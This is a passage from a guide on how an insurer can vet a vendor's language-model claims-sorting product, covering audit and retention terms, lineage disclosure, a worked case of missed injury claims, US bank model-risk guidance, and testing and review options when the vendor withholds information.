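8. **Retention and audit rights.** The vendor should keep the weights, prompts and training records for seven years and let the insurer, or a reviewer it appoints, inspect them. The insurer should also have the right to save every input and output. A customer may dispute a decision long after the vendor has replaced the model.

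The insurer should spell out item 3, even if the vendor has promised a complete inventory. Both templates count distillation (training one model on another's output) as part of a model's lineage, which the EU form does not. But for synthetic data, the G7 inventory covers only the "methods" used to make it, and NIST's draft covers only the "algorithms and software". A vendor could answer either with "a large language model", without naming it.

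Item 8 depends on the vendor staying in business. If the product becomes important, the insurer could pay a third party to hold a copy of the weights and release it if the vendor closes.

The vendor may need help from its own suppliers to answer. In the EU, the vendor could have a legal right to some of Alder Labs' documentation. It should write "unknown" or "withheld" for anything it can't or won't provide.

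Some vendors will refuse to hand over an inventory. Friedman and Leiserson propose requiring these vendors to at least track their components internally and answer specific questions about them. If someone finds a flaw in Alder-8B, the insurer could then ask, "Is any model in our product derived from it?" Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that this relies on the vendor's word, though contract law can discourage false answers.

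The vendor replies on December 1. It identifies the June release, describes the host and settings, agrees to items 7 and 8 except for inspections, and sends the raw results. It withholds the prompt, the labelling rule and the name of the model that wrote the synthetic data.

The raw results explain the disagreement over injury claims. The vendor counted a claim as an injury claim only if the customer had ticked the injury box on the form. The insurer's staff also counted claims that mentioned an injury only in the description.

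| Insurer's injury claims | Number | Sent to specialists | Share (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box ticked | 95 | 89 | 94 |
| Injury mentioned only in the description | 25 | 13 | 52 |
| All | 120 | 102 | 85 |

The vendor's figure was correct under its own definition, as Epic's was for sepsis. But the product misses about half of the claims in which a customer describes an injury, such as "my neck has hurt since the crash", and leaves the box blank. The vendor may also have used the box to label its training data, in which case the model has learned to rely on it. The insurer can't confirm this without the labelling rule.

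### How bank supervisors treat vendor models

Banks have long bought models from vendors, and their supervisors have published guidance on doing so. An insurer doesn't have to follow that guidance, but it is a useful standard for deciding what to do when a vendor won't disclose something.

Buyers should check that they are using the current US bank guidance on model risk, since a vendor checklist that still cites the 2011 version is out of date. The main US bank regulators replaced that version on April 17, 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, formally rescinded it in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

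The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* accepts that a vendor may keep its code, data or methods private, but not as a reason to skip the checks. The bank should still understand the model's design, development data and performance. Its own staff or outsiders should validate the model, normally before anyone uses it, and the bank should keep comparing the model's outputs with actual outcomes. If the bank customises the model, it should document and justify the changes.

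The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. It also excludes generative AI, so ClaimSorter, which is built on a language model, would probably fall outside it even at a bank. Someone could argue, though, that a model that only picks one of four queues isn't being used to generate anything.

In November the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a separate framework for generative AI and agents, named after the US government's new term for AI. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework guides examiners and sets no requirements for banks. It suggests that a bank might link its inventory to each system's provenance and reassess a system after a material change. The insurer's record and item 7 of its request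 would fit these suggestions well.

US regulators have proposed new guidance on managing suppliers in general, which was still open for comment in November (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). State supervisors, who oversee about 79 percent of US banks, have published their own list of questions and documents for examiners (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026).

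### What to do when the vendor refuses

The insurer can deal with some refusals by testing the product itself. Its trial revealed the problem with injury claims before it knew the vendor's definition, and didn't depend on anything the vendor sent. It can also watch for unannounced changes, for example by sending the same 200 claims every month. Only 3 changed queue when it ran them twice in November, so if 17 changed in January, it would have good reason to ask what had happened.

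Testing has limits, though. It can't show whether the vendor had permission to train on other insurers' claims. It can also miss rare faults. If a fault affects one claim in 1,000, the chance that a test of 1,000 claims contains no example of it is:

0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37

The insurer would therefore miss such a fault more than a third of the time.

The insurer can compare the vendor's model with another to see what it would give up by refusing to buy. The Federal Reserve suggests such comparisons when a bank can't easily examine a model's theory. The small model the insurer's own team trained is a good candidate, and the insurer has complete records for it.

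The insurer could also limit what it uses ClaimSorter for. The guidance recommends limits on use or closer monitoring when a bank must use a model before validation is finished. OCC (2026) advises examiners to consider what happens if a system fails, as well as how sophisticated it is. A simple program that can make payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. Almost all of the 120 injury claims were motor claims, so the insurer could let ClaimSorter sort only home claims, though that would change the comparison with its own model.

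| Test claims | Number | ClaimSorter right | Own model right | Only ClaimSorter right | Only own model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 600 | 540 | 528 | 42 | 30 |
| Motor | 400 | 340 | 312 | 38 | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 880 | 840 | 80 | 40 |

On home claims, ClaimSorter leads by only 12, and the same test as before gives z = 12 / √72 ≈ 1.41. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about one time in six, so there is little reason to pay for ClaimSorter if it sorts only home claims. Most of its advantage is on motor claims, where missed injuries are a serious problem.

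To use it there, the insurer needs to know why it misses them. A confidential review might be enough. An outside expert would read the labelling rule, the prompt and the filters under a secrecy agreement, then answer questions for the insurer that both sides had approved in advance, such as "Did the vendor use the injury box to label its training data?" If it did, the vendor could relabel the claims, retrain the model and let the insurer test the result. The vendor would keep its prompt secret and might end up with a better product. The review would apply only to the version the expert saw, so the contract should provide for another review after major changes.

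If the vendor refuses the review as well, the insurer shouldn't buy ClaimSorter. It can use its own model for home claims and leave motor claims to staff for now. That model may have the same trouble with injuries, but the insurer has its training data and can correct the labels.

The insurer should not buy any product that matters, however well it scores, if the vendor refuses to give notice of changes or to let the insurer save inputs and outputs. An unannounced change could invalidate the insurer's test results at any time, and nobody will be able to investigate a disputed claim later without the saved records. The insurer should decide on these conditions before it sends the request, because refusing a product is much harder once staff have got used to it during a trial.
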